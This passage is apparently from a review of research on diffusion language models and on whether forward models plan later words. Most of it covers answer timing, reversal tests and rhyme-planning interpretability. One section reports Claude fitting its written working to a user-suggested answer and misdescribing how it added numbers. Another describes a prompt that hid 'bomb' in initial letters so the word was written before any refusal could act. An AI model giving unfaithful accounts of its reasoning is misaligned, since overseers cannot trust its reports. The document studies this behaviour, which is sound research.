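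This makes LLaDA's stability in *Thinking Out of Order* less impressive. If the model often settles on its answer early even when the working comes first on the page, putting the answer first should make little difference to its score. Yu and colleagues used no blocks, and LLaDA scored about 55 per cent on GSM8K in both formats. Ni and colleagues got 78.6 per cent from the same model with blocks of 32 tokens, which stop an answer from settling far ahead of its working. The prompts and sampling settings also differed, so the comparison is loose, but LLaDA's score may have been stable partly because it was already low with the working first.

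Some of the gain from waiting to answer has more to do with the number of blanks than with logic. With 512 blanks, LLaDA-8B filled in 77 per cent of its working after the answer, when that working could no longer change the result. With 1,024 blanks, the share fell to 2 per cent and the restriction gained only 0.4 points. Dream filled in hardly any of its MATH-500 working after the answer at any length.

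Yeom and colleagues separated the effect of timing from these other influences by testing three models on 640 multiple-choice versions of GSM8K problems. Each model had 280 blanks to fill with working, followed by one for the answer letter. In one condition, the model couldn't fill the answer blank until round 140. In the other, the researchers instead delayed a token of working that would have settled at about the same time as the answer. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy in all three models: 90.0 per cent against 87.5 for LLaDA-8B, 90.6 against 88.4 for LLaDA-1.5, and 69.7 against 55.8 for Dream.

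The answer was in the same position on the page in both conditions, so the difference comes from when the model chose it. This is the clearest evidence that timing itself matters, though the effect is small in two of the models. The reserved blank also made models answer unusually early. LLaDA-8B typically chose a letter in the first 2 per cent of the rounds, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary writing. Yeom and colleagues point out that an early answer is not necessarily a blind guess, because every round passes the whole question through the network.

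### Completing poems backwards

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced LLaDA, tested a different kind of reversal using 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, a model had to produce either the next or the previous one, with no extra training.

| Per cent correct | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
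| LLaDA-8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

GPT-4o shows the large gap that the reversal curse predicts. LLaDA's gap is only 6.4 points, and its developers say that it "effectively addresses" the curse. Random blanking is a good explanation, since it sometimes hides a line and leaves the next one visible, which trains the network to recall in both directions.

LLaDA's gap is smaller mostly because it does worse than GPT-4o on the next line. It scores 34 points lower there and 8 points higher on the previous line, which makes its gap 42 points narrower. The models also differ in size and training data.

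Like other reversed questions, the poem test measures recall, and LLaDA could fill in the previous line in any order. Still, the result shows that a network trained on text need not have a large reversal gap.

### Decoding forced from right to left

The most direct reversal test would force a single trained model to fill in its output from the last position to the first. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) did this for addition, where the digits depend on each other in a known order because each carry passes to the next more significant digit.

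In 5,274 + 1,728, the tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so they pass on the carry from the units. The thousands digit is therefore 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but a network that used only the thousands and hundreds columns might well write 6. Long runs of columns that add up to 9 are rare in random sums, so a network that takes this shortcut can be confident and usually right.

Kim and No tested LLaDA-8B on 200 sums with runs of 28 such columns. It got 17 (8.5 per cent) wrong when the software filled in the highest-confidence digit first, and none wrong when the software filled in the digits from right to left. The network's parameters and the layout of the answer were the same in both cases.

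They studied the mistake more closely in tiny networks trained only on addition. One was trained on the kind of half-finished answers that confidence order produces. On runs of at least 28 columns, it got 9.2 per cent of sums wrong in confidence order and none wrong from right to left. In 751 cases it filled in the digit just above a run before any digit in the run. Every time, it chose the digit as if a carry would arrive when that digit's own column produced one, and as if none would arrive otherwise. The digit was right in the 441 cases where this matched the true carry and wrong in the other 310.

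That is close to pure local pattern-matching, yet the same network does the sum perfectly when the digits come in a different order. Someone who saw only the confident answers would conclude that it couldn't handle long carries. The right-to-left result doesn't prove deep reasoning either, because each digit then depends only on nearby ones, as it does when a forward model writes a sum in reverse.

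The best order differs for other problems. For long mazes, filling in the dead ends first raised accuracy from 93 to 100 per cent. But for nested arithmetic, completing the inner operations first did not consistently help, and on Sudoku the most-confident-first rule beat the orders that Kim and No took from a solver program. A known order of dependence is therefore most useful when confidence leads the model to decide something too soon. With a second training method that favoured easy tokens, even the right order barely helped, as accuracy on the longest runs was 2.6 per cent in confidence order and 3.0 per cent from right to left.

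A worked solution in prose would be a harder test than a sum, because the software would have to start at the last blank before the length of the solution was known, whereas the length of a sum is known. If the working comes before the answer on the page, a model writing from right to left would write the answer first. It would write the answer last if the page began with the answer, after writing the working from the last step to the first. Running both formats in both directions could separate the effect of an early answer from the effect of backward working.

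The effect of filling order may also depend on model size. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, while *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes diffusion models scaled up to 100 billion. A larger network may be able to do more of the calculation before filling in anything, which would make the order of its written steps less important.

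## Do forward models work out later words before writing earlier ones?

The order of the written words can't reveal any calculation a network does before it writes anything. A second model trained backwards can't reveal it either, because it is a separate network. Researchers have to examine the forward model's internal state (the numbers it computes on the way to each token) and alter whatever seems to represent an intermediate fact or a later word. If the output depends on that state, it should change predictably.

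Such experiments show that forward models sometimes work out a later word first and fit earlier words to it, but sometimes produce the same kind of text without doing so.

### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned that "Austin" tends to follow wording like this.

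To find out, the researchers had to interpret the network's internal state. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million units called features, few of which are active at once. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas, and the researchers labelled them by looking at the passages that activated them. Software then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the answer. The resulting map describes the substitute network, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

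In the map, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activated "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that weren't capitals. They found the features for California by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

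The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised association with its wording would have favoured "Austin". Instead, the answer changed to match the altered intermediate fact, as expected if the model used structured inference. But the map also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was using a memorised association alongside the two-step inference.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

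The Dallas sentence needed only one more word. A rhyming couplet is a better test of looking ahead, since the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

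Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made Claude write "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a rabbit. In the map, the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active just before phrases such as "like a", so the planned ending had influenced words well before it. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while activating "green" changed the ending only when done at the line break.

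The researchers then activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases, which would be 35 out of 50 if they tried each word once per poem. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without the intervention Claude continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", but both lines lead sensibly to their final word.

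The 70 per cent measures how well Claude can write towards a word that an experimenter has chosen, not how often it chooses one itself. The figure may also be too high, since one line that Lindsey and colleagues print as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the substitute network missed them or because Claude doesn't always plan.

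On another prompt, Claude wrote a word without any sign of having prepared it. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and included an instruction to put the letters together. Claude did so, but separate groups of features promoted the individual letters, and the researchers found no combined representation of the word. Claude also gave a probability of about 10 per cent to near misses such as "BOMBO". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude hadn't worked out the word before writing it, and so had no chance to refuse at that point.

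### Working that starts from the answer

In a third experiment, the later words determined the earlier ones in a less welcome way. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt claimed that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude can't directly calculate that cosine. In its written working, it gave the value as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. (In radians, the cosine is really about 0.755.)

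The map showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, its working consistently led to the new one. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude found the root correctly whatever answer was suggested, and always finished with the right answer.

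*LEDOM*'s backward model also fitted its working to a total, but it had to write the total first. Claude inferred from right to left even though it wrote from left to right. This counts as structured inference because the division was correct and the output depended on it. However, the written steps described a different inference, so they are no use for checking the answer.

A written explanation can also misdescribe a sound calculation. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of features to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described adding the units and carrying the 1.

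In the cosine problem, the prompt supplied the target, so Claude didn't have to work one out. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial. Their method also can't explain why Claude used the hint, because its maps take the model's attention patterns as given and don't show why it attended to one part of the prompt rather than another.

The researchers also selected the published cases from their successes, and they present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. They estimate that their maps gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these maps capture a small fraction of what the model does. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the Plan?* that outsiders can't repeat the work because Claude's parameters aren't public.

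### The same couplet in a smaller model

Other researchers have therefore looked for planning in open models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Under their strict definition of planning, an early feature has to point to a later word, and suppressing it has to change the next token and at least one other token before the later word, and remove the later word from the output. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Gemma rhymed as well as Claude had, apparently by improvising, so a good couplet is not evidence of planning.

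The same model did plan in some short programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. It wrote a comma after the list's name partly because it was planning to write a "1" several tokens later, which would select the second item. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for that "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. Of 60 tasks the model could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left the other 36 unclassified, so these figures don't show how common planning is even in this set of tasks.

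### One word ahead, or a whole line?

A much simpler test is whether a model chooses "a" or "an" to fit the noun it will write next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Emmanuel Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

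Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed such features, the models got "an" wrong more often. When they amplified the features fivefold in cases where a model had failed, the model did much better. Neither change had much effect with nouns that take "a", which is the more common article and probably the default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" raises the probability of "an" through a direct association, without planning. They amplified the noun's features while freezing all the others, and the effect was much weaker than when the others could change. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through intermediate features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

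Some of the smaller models computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", without fitting the verb to the number. For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if an internal representation causes the later word and also causes the model to write a context that suits it. Being able to read a future word from the model's internal state isn't enough, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later numbers but doesn't need to plan them.

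By that standard, Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in couplets. They changed features for the sound at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. When they removed the last word and let the steered model supply it again, it produced the new rhyme just as often after the original wording as after the altered wording. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

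Maar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, and describe planning as "a universal mechanism". They steered a model from one rhyme to another by averaging its internal state over many lines with each rhyme, then adding the difference between the two averages at a single token. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick". Without steering, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would have written that the house stood for years "enduring every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

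They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete the rest. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often from steered lines as from ordinary ones. For example, the word "and" after "enduring sun" leads naturally to "rain".

The studies disagree partly because the model had different cues available when it supplied the missing word. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could get the rhyme from either, and the wording in between might have made little difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, which makes their test more sensitive, but it may also detect effects other than planning. Lines that end in the same sound may share subjects (light, night and sight, for example), so steering towards a rhyme could also steer towards a topic,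 and the topic alone would make some rhyming words more likely.

Both studies found that models can work out the next word before writing the current one. In all 23 models Maar and colleagues tested, steering towards a different answer also changed the choice between "a" and "an" before it.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues could steer every model by changing its state at the last word of the first line. This is rather like replacing that word, so it shows that the model uses the word when writing the next line, but not that it has already selected an ending. Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were stronger evidence of planning, because they represented candidate endings that weren't in the prompt.

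Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families to see whether the information moves to the line break. In the largest model of each family, simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the state at one token with the state from a run in which the first line ended differently, for example in "fear" instead of "fright". The table gives the share of continuations that switched to the new rhyme when the state was replaced in every layer at once.

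| Per cent switched | State replaced at last word | State replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. In the other 13 models, replacing the stored state switched at most 7 per cent of continuations, even where a classifier could easily identify the rhyme from it. The percentages are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be due to sampling. Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

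Ma and Rui's result shows that a classifier's success can't count as evidence of planning, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. The result doesn't prove that the other models fail to plan, since the rhyme word could still influence earlier words in the second line if a model keeps attending to it.

### How much ordinary writing depends on looking ahead?

One well-tested couplet is enough to refute the claim that a left-to-right writer can only continue locally, because that claim allows no exceptions. But one couplet can't show how often models do more than continue locally. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) was an early attempt to find out.

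The state a transformer computes at one token is available at all later ones, and they proposed two reasons why it might be useful there. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes information it doesn't need for the next token because that information will help later. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the network computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

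Ordinary training encourages both breadcrumbs and pre-caching, because an error in predicting the twentieth token also adjusts what the network computes at the tenth. Wu and colleagues blocked those adjustments in what they call myopic training, so that each position learned only from its own prediction. A model trained this way can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

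They first tried it on an artificial task where pre-caching helps. The model reads a series of random numbers, and at each step it must either repeat the current number or give the sum of ten sines, one calculated from each of the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, but it can calculate each one in advance, when it reads the number. The ordinarily trained model did this. When 30 per cent of the steps required the sum, its error score was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

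The result was very different on ordinary text. A GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that saw only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier context (1.93 of 2.05 nats), which suggests that a model this small relies mainly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

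Later work on ordinary text also points to breadcrumbs. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a simple predictor used Gemma 2's internal state to guess tokens up to five places ahead. Features that had developed to help predict later tokens contributed less to these guesses than features that helped with the next token. As a control for their couplets, Ma and Rui tried to predict later tokens in ordinary text, and by eight tokens ahead their classifiers did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

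How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's computation before each token was related mainly to the next few tokens when the text came from a formal grammar, but carried information about much later steps when the task was to find a path.

These averages don't measure what share of a model's output depends on planning. Like the gap between forward and backward models, Wu and colleagues' 0.12 nats may come mostly from a few tokens, such as an article before a noun or a bracket that opens a formula. Even if a model rarely needs to plan a word, that word may determine whether a proof or program works.

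How often models plan ahead may also be changing as training changes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, which let models use a shortcut during training on the path-star puzzle, also puts little pressure on them to plan "accountant" before writing "an". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may face more pressure to look ahead. Nobody seems to have tested this by intervening on a representative sample of a current reasoning model's text.
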